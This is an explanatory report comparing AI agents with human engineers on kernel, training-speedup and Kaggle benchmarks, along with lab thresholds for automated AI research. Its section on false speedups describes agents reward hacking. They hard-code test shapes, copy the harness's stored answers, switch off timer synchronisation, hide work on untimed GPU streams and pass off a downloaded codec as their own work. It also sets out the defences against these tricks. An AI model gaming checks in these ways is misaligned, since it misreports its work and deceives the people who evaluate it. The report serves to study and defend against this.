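Agents have beaten some strong human work, including a FlashAttention kernel, Nvidia's published training recipes and a codec for video models. But the people who did that work weren't competing with an agent and often had other goals, such as supporting many input shapes. The tests also didn't record how long the human work took. In a fair comparison, people and agents start from the same code and have the same tools, hardware and budget. The people have to be qualified, and paid well enough to try hard. The test also has to be of medium difficulty, because one that everyone passes or everyone fails can't show which did better.

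How well agents compare with humans can depend heavily on which humans are chosen. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed two groups of programmers on the same fixes to METR's code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintain the code. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An agent can therefore match a skilled newcomer and still be far behind an engineer who knows the system.

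### RE-Bench from 2024 to 2026

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare agents directly with human experts. It has seven research engineering tasks, each meant to take a person eight hours. Two are systems tasks: optimising a kernel, and cutting the running time of a fine-tuning script without changing the model it produces. Both agents and humans can score above the reference solution, so they can keep improving after matching it.

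Agents in 2024 did better than people on short time budgets and worse on long ones. METR (2026) explains this with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent quickly runs out of improvements it can find, while a person works more slowly but keeps finding new ones. Under this model, a lab can't double the gain by running a cheap agent twice, because the second run mostly finds the same improvements as the first.

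Newer models do far better, according to pass rates compiled from METR's published logs on Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page. Kwa and colleagues count a run as passing if it reaches the average score of human runs lasting seven to nine hours.

| Model | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
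| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

The pass mark is the average human score, so if human scores are spread evenly around it, about half of the experts' eight-hour runs would pass. By that standard, Opus 4.5 already roughly matched an expert working for eight hours, and Opus 4.6 clearly did better. The pass rates do not show how much better, or whether people would regain the lead with more time, as they did in 2024. Some passes may also be the result of reward hacking, since *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes the fine-tuning script as the benchmark's most hackable task.

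A test that one model passes 97% of the time can't rank the stronger models that followed it. Most of METR's other tasks have the same problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that these tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less.

### Medals in Kaggle competitions

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compares agents with many more people, though under looser conditions. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model from a given dataset. The subjects range from whale calls to ancient scrolls. An agent gets 24 hours and one GPU, and wins a medal if its predictions would have earned one on the original leaderboard. Bronze requires a top 10% finish in a competition with at least 1,000 teams, but only a top 40% finish in one with fewer than 250.

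The score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. A perfect score would be exceptional for a person, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different competitions. But the comparison is unequal in both directions, because human teams often had weeks or months, while agents can use methods that did not exist when the older competitions took place.

In 2024, the best system was OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle. It won medals in 16.9% of attempts, and in 34.1% of competitions when taking the best of eight attempts. The leaderboard on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page shows how much scores rose in the next 16 months. The middle columns group the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding training time.

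| System | Date | Under 2 hours | 2 to 10 hours | Over 10 hours | All | Uses leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | Feb 2026 | 91% | 73% | 71% | 78% | Yes |
| LoongFlow | Feb 2026 | 77% | 63% | 40% | 63% | Yes |
| MLEvolve | Feb 2026 | 80% | 58% | 42% | 61% | No |
| PiEvolve | Jan 2026 | 80% | 59% | 40% | 61% | No |
| AIDE with o1-preview | Oct 2024 | 36% | 8% | 12% | 17% | No |

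The last column matters because some of the datasets accidentally contain the answers. In a competition to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed, one field names the giver, which reveals the outcome. OpenAI lists four competitions out of 75 with leaks of this kind, so they can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a system's score. That is enough to explain LoongFlow's lead over the best systems that don't use leaks, but not Disarray's lead of 16 points. A later system, *EurekAgent* (2026), won medals in 86% of its competitions, but it entered only seven, with one run each.

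Agents may also remember solutions from their training data, because Kaggle's winners often publish theirs. Chan and colleagues found little sign of this in GPT-4o. The model did no better on competitions whose web pages and discussions seemed familiar to it. Its medal rate was 8.5% with the original competition descriptions and 8.4% when all of them were rewritten to make the competitions hard to recognise. The tests did not cover newer models, whose training data may include more of the published solutions.

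MLE-bench covers a large part of an ML engineer's work, including preparing data, choosing a model, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs badly. It leaves out most systems work, because only the predictions are scored and nothing has to run on more than one GPU. Agents can evidently win medals without using their hardware well. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences small enough to be noise. Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use the second GPU in the two-GPU logs they read. The agents also rarely considered how long their code would take to run, and some crashed their machines by filling the memory or disk.

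### Repeating what people had already done

The nanoGPT speedrun is closer to systems work. In this public contest, people compete to train a small language model (124 million parameters) on eight H100s until its prediction error, or loss, falls to 3.28 in the shortest time. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Some records made the model learn more from each training step, and others made the steps faster, for example with better kernels. The code for every record is public, so an agent can start from the same code that a person did.

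*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns the early records into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent receives the code of one record and has to match the next. It is scored on how much of the speedup between the two records it recovers, as a fraction of the total.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, also tested the agents with hints that described what the next record had changed, given as pseudocode, a plain description or a short paper. With all three hints together, the best agent, based on o3-mini, recovered 46%. Since the hints had already supplied the idea, this shortfall shows that the agents were weak at implementation as well as invention.

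The agents also had trouble building on their own work. In a separate test, o3-mini had to start each task from the code it had written for the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third.

### 153 runs on the optimiser track

Agents did much better a year later, though on a different version of the contest. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), from the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect, describes 153 runs with 18 models on the speedrun's optimiser track, which counts training steps instead of time. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and some lasted more than eight days. The paper cites much smaller in-house tests by Anthropic, on a machine without GPUs, and by OpenAI, on one H100 for less than a day.

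The agents started from code that needed 3,290 steps to reach the target loss. To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times with fixed random seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859. The small margin below the 3.28 target left about a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck.

The table shows some of the results on Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* page.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Share of gap closed | Length of run |
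|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (best harness) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

The gap is the distance from the starting code to the human record of 2,600 steps, so the two highest shares are:

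Fable 5: (3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564/690 = 81.7%

Opus 5: (3,290 − 2,920) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 370/690 = 53.6%

The arithmetic is right, but both ends of the scale are debatable. The contest accepts the starting code at 3,250 steps, and the 40 extra steps come from Prime Intellect's stricter test. The human record only had to pass the contest's test and was still awaiting acceptance. If the record also needed 40 more steps under the stricter test, Fable 5's share would be 87%.

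The date of the record matters much more. Prime Intellect's earlier experiment, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), reports a best human result of 2,990 steps in May and 2,930 steps for an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7. Against that human record, Fable 5's run would have closed 188% of the gap. The 2,600-step claim also came after the agents had set public records, so it may build partly on their results.

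The ranking of the models is uncertain too. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, kept the best after 24 hours and continued it if it looked promising. Fable 5's run lasted three times as long as Opus 5's. At 24 hours the two were 35 steps apart, less than the typical difference of 54 steps between two runs of the same model. The larger differences, such as the one between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, are hard to explain by luck.

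The models mostly found the same ideas, all of them similar to published ones. The better models tested their ideas more carefully. They repeated borderline tests with several random seeds, removed changes that no longer helped, and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the code had changed. Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Grok 4.5, by contrast, twice rejected a useful technique because of bugs in its own implementation. Fable 5 also kept improving for days, closing 41% of the gap after 24 hours and 82% by the end.

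### Fewer steps or faster steps?

A lower step count does not necessarily mean faster training, because

training time = number of steps × time per step

Cutting the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 saves 17% of the time if each step takes as long as before, but saves nothing if the new method makes each step 21% slower. This can happen because a better optimiser often does more computation per step. The winning changes on the optimiser track adjusted how the model learns, through the optimiser's updates, the learning-rate schedule and the averaging of weights. They are therefore evidence of skill at ML research, but provide little evidence of skill at sharding, kernels or communication.

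### What the same money buys from people

METR tested six models on the original contest, which is scored on time, so making steps faster counts as much as using fewer of them. The agents started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 on GPUs and the language model over five days.

To compare agents with people, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. A language model's estimates for all the recent records, corrected using the interviews, came to about 16 hours per 1%. METR values this time at $150 an hour and rounds the cost to $2,500 per 1%. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget.

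Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their code again. At METR's rate, a 1.5% improvement would cost $3,750 in human labour, much less than the agent's full budget. The newer models gained about the same amount each time their spending doubled, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 brought no more than going from $500 to $1,000. Another $5,000 of human work, by contrast, should bring 2%.

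The horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $2,500 figure may be too low. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over 18 records, that is 28 hours per record, more than the 24-hour average from the interviews. METR's agents were also wasteful. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, while the two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on GPUs for all their records. METR expects that a better harness would cut the agents' costs without making their final code much faster.

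The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted those responsible for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was a systems change by GPT-5.5, which found from the step times in its logs that data loading was slow and rewrote that part for a gain of 0.4%. The maintainer rejected tricks that worked only for this exact target loss, such as freezing part of the model when the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Most of the other changes were "fiddling with knobs", which was useful here but is less likely to help with other models.

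Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took part in both studies, so comparing their results helps to explain why the headline findings look so different. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8.3% on the optimiser track but cut training time by only 1.5% in METR's study. The optimiser track started from a baseline far behind the record, so known ideas could still bring large gains, whereas METR started from a record that people had been improving for almost two years. Agents also made limited progress in Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, which Prime Intellect summarises, recovering less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days on eight H100s.

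Models' memory of later improvements can distort any test that starts from an old speedrun record. METR first tried a record from November 2024 but discarded the results because the models could recall later improvements. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named one. When METR asked about records set after March 2026, none of the models could describe them. Prime Intellect's agents had no internet access, but they may still have used improvements learned in training.

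### Newcomers, regulars and crowds

These comparisons rest on little data about human performance. METR's cost estimate depends on two people's memories of six records. RE-Bench has better data because people worked on its tasks under a time limit, but those people were new to the tasks. One speedrun contributor needed about 70 hours for a first record, mostly to learn the code and the submission process, and about 10 minutes for the latest one, though the contributor called that unrepresentative. At that rate, a newcomer would still be learning when an eight-hour session ended. Short tests therefore probably favour agents, which can read a codebase in minutes.

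A community's record has the opposite bias. METR estimates that the speedrun had taken about 1,650 hours of work by April 2026, and that this work was worth $250,000, 25 times the budget of one of METR's agents. The record combines the best ideas of 38 people and leaves out other people's failed attempts. An agent that closes most of the gap to such a record has done more than most individual engineers could in the same week, even if it never sets a record.

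Four of the speedrun's 77 records credit both an AI agent and a person. METR rates all four as fairly shallow, but not clearly shallower than recent human records. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The teams did not disclose how much compute the agents used, and it is unclear how much the people guided them.

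## When is a reported speedup not real?

A speedup is real if the new code does the same job as the old code, the timer covers all of its work, the old code was a fair comparison, and the gain appears again when someone repeats the measurement. Code can fail this standard by skipping part of the computation, returning stored answers, interfering with the timer, or working only on the test's inputs. These are often cases of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the intended task. But an honest team can also report a false speedup if the baseline was too slow, the measurement was lucky, or the model learned something different in the faster training run.

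### Code that skips the work

Researchers at Meta and Stanford tested seven models on KernelBench's tasks in May 2026 and published the results in July as *KernelBench-Verified*. One task was ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test fills the input with random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 passed this test with an apparent 374-fold speedup by writing a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it measured exactly 4,096 by 393,216, the size used in the test. For any other size, the kernel computed ReLU.

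The reported 374-fold speedup is impossible. The input holds 1.6 billion numbers of 4 bytes each, so the kernel has to read 6.4 GB and write the same amount. The H200 GPU in this test moves at most 4.8 TB per second, so the job takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. PyTorch would have had to take about a second for the speedup to be that large.

*KernelBench-Verified* catches the trick with hidden tests that keep the input's shape but multiply its values by 3, 0.01 or −1. The negative inputs expose the ReLU kernel, which would pass a test that changed only the shape because it handles other shapes correctly. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one model had a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. Some of these failures were ordinary mistakes. For example, one GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which was accurate enough for the standard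 inputs but not for larger or smaller ones.

Even with the hidden tests and a stricter baseline, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two language models reviewed their code, and both flagged the same six. People then judged two of the six to be legitimate and four to be hacks, though two of those four are less clear than the ReLU case:

- Kimi K2.6's kernel averages an error over a table with 32,768 rows and as many columns. It applied each label to a row instead of a column, but over a billion random entries the two averages almost coincide, so it passed every test. This looks like a bug, since the correct version would probably be about as fast.
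- GPT-5.5's kernel calculates the running product of a row of numbers and stops when the product reaches zero. Zero times any ordinary number is still zero, so the answer is right for ordinary inputs. The speedup of 4.3 is what misleads. Random numbers between 0 and 1 bring the product to zero within about 150 of the 32,768 steps, and other data might never do so.

Sometimes a speedup is not real because the task is flawed. Three KernelBench tasks combine operations so that the correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, for speedups of 34x, 71x and 235x. The zeros are correct, so no correctness test can reject them, and the researchers therefore removed the tasks.

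### Stored answers and false clocks

A benchmark usually runs a kernel many times to get a reliable average, so an agent can compute the answer once and reuse it. Luo and colleagues sometimes saw speedups above 1,000x in early runs on their mixture-of-experts kernel. The test program kept its inputs at the same memory addresses, and an agent had written code that cached each output under the address of its input. After the first run, the kernel only had to look up the answer. Luo and colleagues then banned such caches in every agent's instructions. If a cache would also help in real use, the agent has to report speeds both with and without a cached answer.

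The first case to attract wide public attention was the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent system that Sakana AI announced in February 2025. Sakana claimed that the system's kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, but outside programmers soon found that at least one was slower. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check, and began correcting its results. Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana later proposed tougher tests in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025).

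Later in 2025, METR described similar behaviour by OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. On RE-Bench's kernel task, o3 wrote code that searched the running test program for the correct answer, which the program had already calculated for its own check, and returned it. The code also switched off the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs on RE-Bench, but in under 1% of runs on a larger set of other tasks. METR thinks this is probably because RE-Bench lets agents see the whole scoring function.

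Lin and colleagues give the most detailed count. They recorded what Nvidia's own agents tried while writing baseline kernels for SOL-ExecBench. The evaluation rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| Exploit | Rejected submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate with less precise numbers than the task requires, then convert the result back | 259 | Tighter limits on numerical error |
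| Replace the functions that measure time | 134 | Check that these functions are still at their original memory addresses |
| Do the work where the timer does not record it | 100 | Ban extra work queues |
| Return stored answers | 67 | Copy the inputs to a new address before each run |
| Others, such as calculating only until the correctness check has passed | 29 | Repeat the check with new random inputs, count active threads and review the code |

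Code can hide work from the timer because a GPU can run several queues of operations, called streams, at once. If a kernel needs 100 microseconds and runs for 95 of them on a stream that the timer ignores, it appears to take 5 microseconds, a false 20x speedup. In a particularly obscure case, one agent's code recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay later, a standard way to save launch time, but the recording missed the kernel. The first pass produced the correct output and passed the check, but the benchmark timed the replays, which contained no work.

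It is hard to tell from the code whether an agent planned such a result or kept a mistake because it scored well, but the speedup is false either way. The 14.5% figure counts only the exploits that Nvidia detected, and the unnamed agents behind it may behave differently from other models.

### Passing the tests but breaking the instructions

Tests of speed and correctness can't detect every broken rule. Hu and colleagues describe five Infrathon submissions that a reviewing model rejected before they reached the private tests. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 was supposed to design a codec for a video model's stored attention data, but it downloaded the weights of the human-designed codec from the internet and submitted them as its own. The codec that later beat the human design was a separate solution.

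Two of the other rejected solutions, from Claude and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, added up the attention weights before rounding them, although the instructions required rounding first. Their errors were below 40% of the permitted amount on every public test, so those tests could not detect the wrong order. DeepSeek also submitted a training program that reported its logs as saved before it had finished writing them to disk. This saves waiting time, but a crash before the write finishes would lose the logs. GLM 5.3 Flash replaced an output layer that the task said must stay unchanged.

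After the rejections, the agents corrected their work or went back to earlier versions. One weakness is that the reviewer, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the six models compared, so it judged its own submissions as well as those of the other models.

The agents that avoided FlyDSL in Yang and colleagues' tests are a milder case. A program that calls ready-made functions may run well, but it is not evidence that the model can write the kernel.

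### A baseline that is too slow

An agent can write correct code, measure it properly and still report a misleading speedup if the original code was needlessly slow. In KernelBench's standard test, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. A one-line setting called TF32 rounds the numbers slightly so that the GPU's much faster matrix units can multiply them. An agent's kernel that uses TF32 looks impressive compared with PyTorch without it, although any user could have changed the setting.

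*KernelBench-Verified* turns the setting on in the baseline. This change and the hidden tests together cut GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels are slower than PyTorch on average. The other six models range from 0.47 to 0.80. On tasks that combine several operations, the setting alone lowers GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lower it to 0.85. On single operations, where shortcuts are easier, the hidden tests lower it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the setting lowers it to 0.90.

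But the new baseline may be too harsh. On one task, GPT-5.5's kernel used Nvidia's standard library for the matrix product and fused the four smaller operations that follow. It took almost five times as long as PyTorch. The researchers say that fusing the smaller operations saves little because the matrix product takes most of the time, but that does not explain such a large slowdown. The kernel's matrix product probably ran without the faster mode. If so, the 0.88 partly measures whether a model turned that mode on.

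A test with 16-bit numbers avoids this problem, because PyTorch then uses the matrix units by default. With five attempts per task and no feedback between them, GPT-5.5 had a mean speedup over ordinary PyTorch of 0.90 on single operations, 1.63 on combined operations and 1.12 on complete models. It therefore beat PyTorch on average where there were operations to fuse, but not on single operations. It also made more errors in this test, producing correct kernels for 85% of the combined tasks instead of 99%.

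Lin and colleagues treat lower precision as an exploit unless the output keeps the required format and meets tight error limits, while *KernelBench-Verified* builds lower precision into the baseline. Both policies can be fair, as long as the agent knows the rule and the baseline follows it too.

### The luckiest of many runs

An agent that tries many useless changes and keeps the version with the highest reading will report a gain that does not exist. If measurements vary with a standard deviation of 1%, the false gain grows with the number of candidates as follows:

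| Equally fast candidates | Average false gain of the best | Chance that at least one appears more than 3% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 74% |

The table assumes normally distributed noise and an exactly known baseline. When Fan and colleagues repeated identical training runs, the standard deviation was between 0.49% and 1.29%, depending on the model. At 1.29%, the best of 20 equally fast recipes would look 2.4% faster. ATTUNE's requirement of at least a 3% gain is therefore sensible for a campaign of about ten launches, but too low for a search that tries a thousand.

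The remedy is to measure the winner again and ignore the reading that made it win. If the change made no difference, the new reading will show no gain on average. Fan and colleagues run the original and winning recipes at least twice more in random order, so that a gradual change in the cluster's speed doesn't favour either. METR timed GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4.1's speedrun code again for the same reason, and the apparent gains disappeared.

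Small real gains are expensive to confirm. To show that a gain is three times its standard error, each version needs

number of runs = 18 × (noise / gain)²

With 1% noise, detecting a 3% gain takes 2 runs of each version. Detecting a 0.4% gain, like the one GPT-5.5 got from faster data loading in the speedrun, would take about 113 runs of each. A large company might find a 0.4% gain worth having, but an automatic tuner with a 3% margin would discard it.

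### Why training is harder to check than a kernel

Speedups are harder to verify for training runs than for kernels. A slow reference program can produce a kernel's correct output for any input within seconds, but finding out exactly what model a slow training recipe would have produced requires running it to the end, which takes the time the faster recipe was meant to save. Short comparisons are also unreliable, because tiny rounding differences grow with every update. Fan and colleagues saw the losses of identical recipes on GLM-4.7-Flash differ by as much as 16.5% at the fourth step.

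A harmless-looking setting can change what the model learns without causing an error. In a mixture-of-experts model, a "capacity factor" limits how many tokens each expert accepts and drops the rest. Training gets faster, but the model learns less from the dropped tokens. Another setting shrinks the gradients that GPUs send one another, but also makes the training software add them up in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. A training job with either setting would finish normally and show higher throughput.

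ATTUNE, which had large reported gains on some recipes (see the previous sections), uses two checks that the agent cannot change. Fan and colleagues call them the correctness gate.

The configuration check comes first, before a run starts. It compares the new job's settings with the original's after the software has worked out all their side effects, since one option may silently change another. It then puts each change into one of three classes:

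- Known invalid changes alter the data, batch, optimiser, loss, expert routing or number format, or trigger a known bug. The list contains 182 settings as well as the bugs, and the check refuses any job that uses them.
- Known valid changes only alter where or how the computer does the same calculation. A replacement kernel belongs here only if its error, compared with a 32-bit reference, is no more than about twice that of the original code.
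- All other changes are unknown. The check lets them through and lists them for a person to review.

The loss check follows the run. It requires every recorded loss to be a finite number, and the loss at the first training step to satisfy

|new loss − original loss| / original loss ≤ 5%

At this point both recipes have the same weights and have processed the same batch, and neither has updated the model, so their losses should differ only by rounding. If the original loss is 2.00, the new one must be between 1.90 and 2.10.

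Fan and colleagues tested the gate on runs for which they already knew the right verdict:

| Type of run | Correct verdicts | Change in first-step loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 460 of 460 passed | Under 2% |
| Fault in the configuration | 29 of 29 refused | From almost 0% to 768% |
| Fault in the forward pass | 5 of 5 caught | 151% to 872% |
| Fault in the model's updates | 0 of 9 caught | 0% to 2% |

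The gate met its main design goal of not rejecting any sound recipe. The result for configuration faults is weaker than it looks, because 19 of the 29 were the same mistake, an uneven division of a model into pipeline stages, and those runs took place before that mistake was added to the list. The test shows only that the check rejects faults already on its list. The loss check would have caught these 19 anyway, because they at least tripled the loss, but it would have missed most of the other ten. For example, raising the learning rate tenfold changed the first loss by only 0.02%.

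The nine missed faults show the limit of looking at the first step. In five, the GPUs failed to combine some of their gradients, but the first loss was identical because the model had not yet used a gradient. Two others removed the part of the loss that spreads work evenly among experts, one applied the loss to the wrong tokens, and one added gradients that the software should have averaged. This last fault was a real bug in the training software, not one the researchers had planted.

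ATTUNE also tested two other quick signals, and neither helped. Correct changes moved the size of the first gradient by anything from −68% to +907%, so no threshold was useful. Checking the loss at the second step caught none of the nine faults. A standard comparison of whole loss curves was too strict. It rejected 151 of 702 pairs of runs that used the same recipe, so ATTUNE reports the comparison but does not act on it.

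Fan and colleagues argue that the missed faults matter less for ATTUNE because it changes settings, not code. This is reasonable, but the gate would give little protection against an agent that rewrites the training program, as agents do in the speedrun and in Infrathon's system tasks.

A longer run is the best available check that a faster recipe still trains the model as well. Fan and colleagues trained MiniMax-M2 for 1,000 steps, once with the original recipe and twice with a tuned one. Near the end, the losses of the original and tuned recipes differed by 0.89% on average, about the same as the 0.93% difference between the two identical tuned runs. The tuned recipe therefore seems to train the model equally well. Based on the measured speeds, the three runs used about 1,100 GPU-hours, more than five times as many as the campaign that found the tuned recipe.

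### What the defences cost

Most of the tricks in this section have a defence that works, but each defence excludes something useful or leaves a gap.

| Defence | What it stops | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| New input values in the same shape | Answers fitted to the test | Misses errors that average out |
| New memory addresses and a cleared cache | Stored answers | Can mislead if a real model would have the data in its cache |
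| A ban on extra streams | Work hidden from the timer | Also rules out legitimate overlap |
| A fixed chip speed | Noise from changing clock rates | The chip may run faster in real use |
| A minimum gain and a second measurement | Lucky readings | More runs, and small real gains go unnoticed |
| A list of forbidden settings | Known changes to training | Someone has to keep it up to date for each model |

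A kernel's bottleneck in a test that fixes the GPU's clock speed may differ from its bottleneck in use, because arithmetic speeds up with the clock but memory bandwidth does not. Lin and colleagues hold the B200's clock at 1,500 MHz, whereas the same type of GPU ran at about 1,600 to 1,950 MHz in Luo and colleagues' profiles.

A stricter limit on numerical error can raise the mean speedup without making any kernel faster. When *KernelBench-Verified* applied a limit one-tenth as large to the same kernels, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its mean speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The stricter limit excluded operations that add up many numbers, where rounding errors are naturally larger, and GPT-5.5's kernels for these tended to be slow.

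Code review is the only defence here that could have caught the downloaded codec, but language models are inconsistent reviewers. In the audit of 453 fast kernels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14 and GPT-5.5 flagged 40, with only six in common. Many of the other flags concerned unusual inputs, such as infinities. A team that relied on one reviewer would have to reject many acceptable kernels or pay an engineer to check each flagged one. Lin and colleagues use a language model for routine checks and have people inspect every kernel that might become a new baseline.

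Showing the agent less also helps. Yang and colleagues hide the origin of each operation and the hardware limit used for scoring, so an agent can't look up the original kernel by name or aim at the limit. In *KernelBench-Verified*, the four hacks that survived the tests disappeared when the researchers removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompt and asked for new kernels. However, agents need the dimensions to write fast code. One legitimate GPT-5.5 kernel was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch partly because it was written for exactly 64 channels, which let the compiler keep all intermediate values in the chip's fastest storage.

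## How much of AI research and development does this skill cover?

Systems optimisation is one part of AI research and development (R&D). Researchers also have to choose questions, invent methods, decide which experiments are worth running and judge what the results mean. Agents do best when they have a number to improve, such as a kernel's running time, and can measure each attempt quickly. Much of the other work has no such number and no quick feedback. AI companies still watch this skill closely, because an AI that makes AI training faster could help speed up its own development.

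### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI

The leading companies have safety frameworks, which are their own policies on the capabilities that call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a threshold for automated R&D that its models can cross in either of two ways:

1. Substitution: the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
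2. Acceleration: Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

"Double" here means that one year brings as much progress as two years normally would. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and its algorithmic efficiency each year, so its effective computing power grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

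If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security projects, keep full logs of its AI development, systematically test how its models behave, and have at least one outside expert review its risk reports. Crossing the threshold does not commit it to stop.

Other companies set different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has a "High" level for a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Its "Critical" level requires fully automated AI research, or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves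 AI, at a similar cost. Very good engineering alone might reach OpenAI's High level, but full automation, which appears in all three frameworks, also requires research ability.

### Anthropic's speedup tests

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on abilities and risks, with each major model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one model. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted partners. The card reports results on five automated tasks, two of which are systems optimisation, and compares them with estimates of human working time.

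| Task | Measure | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | Best speedup | 399 | 431 | 4 = 1 hour, 200 = 8 hours, 300 = 40 hours |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | Average speedup | 60.81 | 69.61 | Above 4 = 4 to 8 hours |
| Forecast a time series | Error (lower is better) | 4.55 | 4.51 | Below 5.3 = 40 hours |
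| Train a four-legged robot | Best score | 30.87 | 29.54 | Above 12 = 4 hours |
| Write a compiler for a new language | Complex tests passed | 77.2% | 85.3% | 90% = 40 hours |

The human times can't be used to convert the top scores into hours. Mythos 5's training speedup is 17 times the only speedup with a human time for that task, but a person would not necessarily need 17 times as long to reach it. On the kernel task, a speedup of 200 takes a person only eight times as long as a speedup of 4, while going from 200 to 300 takes another 32 hours. There is no human time for kernel speedups above 300.

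Speedups this large are possible only because the starting code was very slow. If the new code does the same arithmetic on the same chip, a 69.61-fold speedup means the original used at most 1/69.61, or 1.4%, of the chip's peak rate. The Nvidia recipe for Llama-3.1-70B that ATTUNE tuned started at 36% of peak, so tuning could have made it at most 2.8 times as fast. ATTUNE's 26% gain on that recipe may therefore have been harder to achieve than a much larger speedup on Anthropic's task.

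Anthropic also found a fault in its training test. The measured speed depends on the virtual machine's CPU, and Anthropic hadn't controlled which CPU earlier runs used. In June 2026 it reran the test on a single type of CPU, with about 30 attempts per model. For each attempt, it took the fastest version that passed all correctness tests, then averaged the speedups.

| Model | Speedup first published | Speedup in the new test |
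|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99 | 3.95 |
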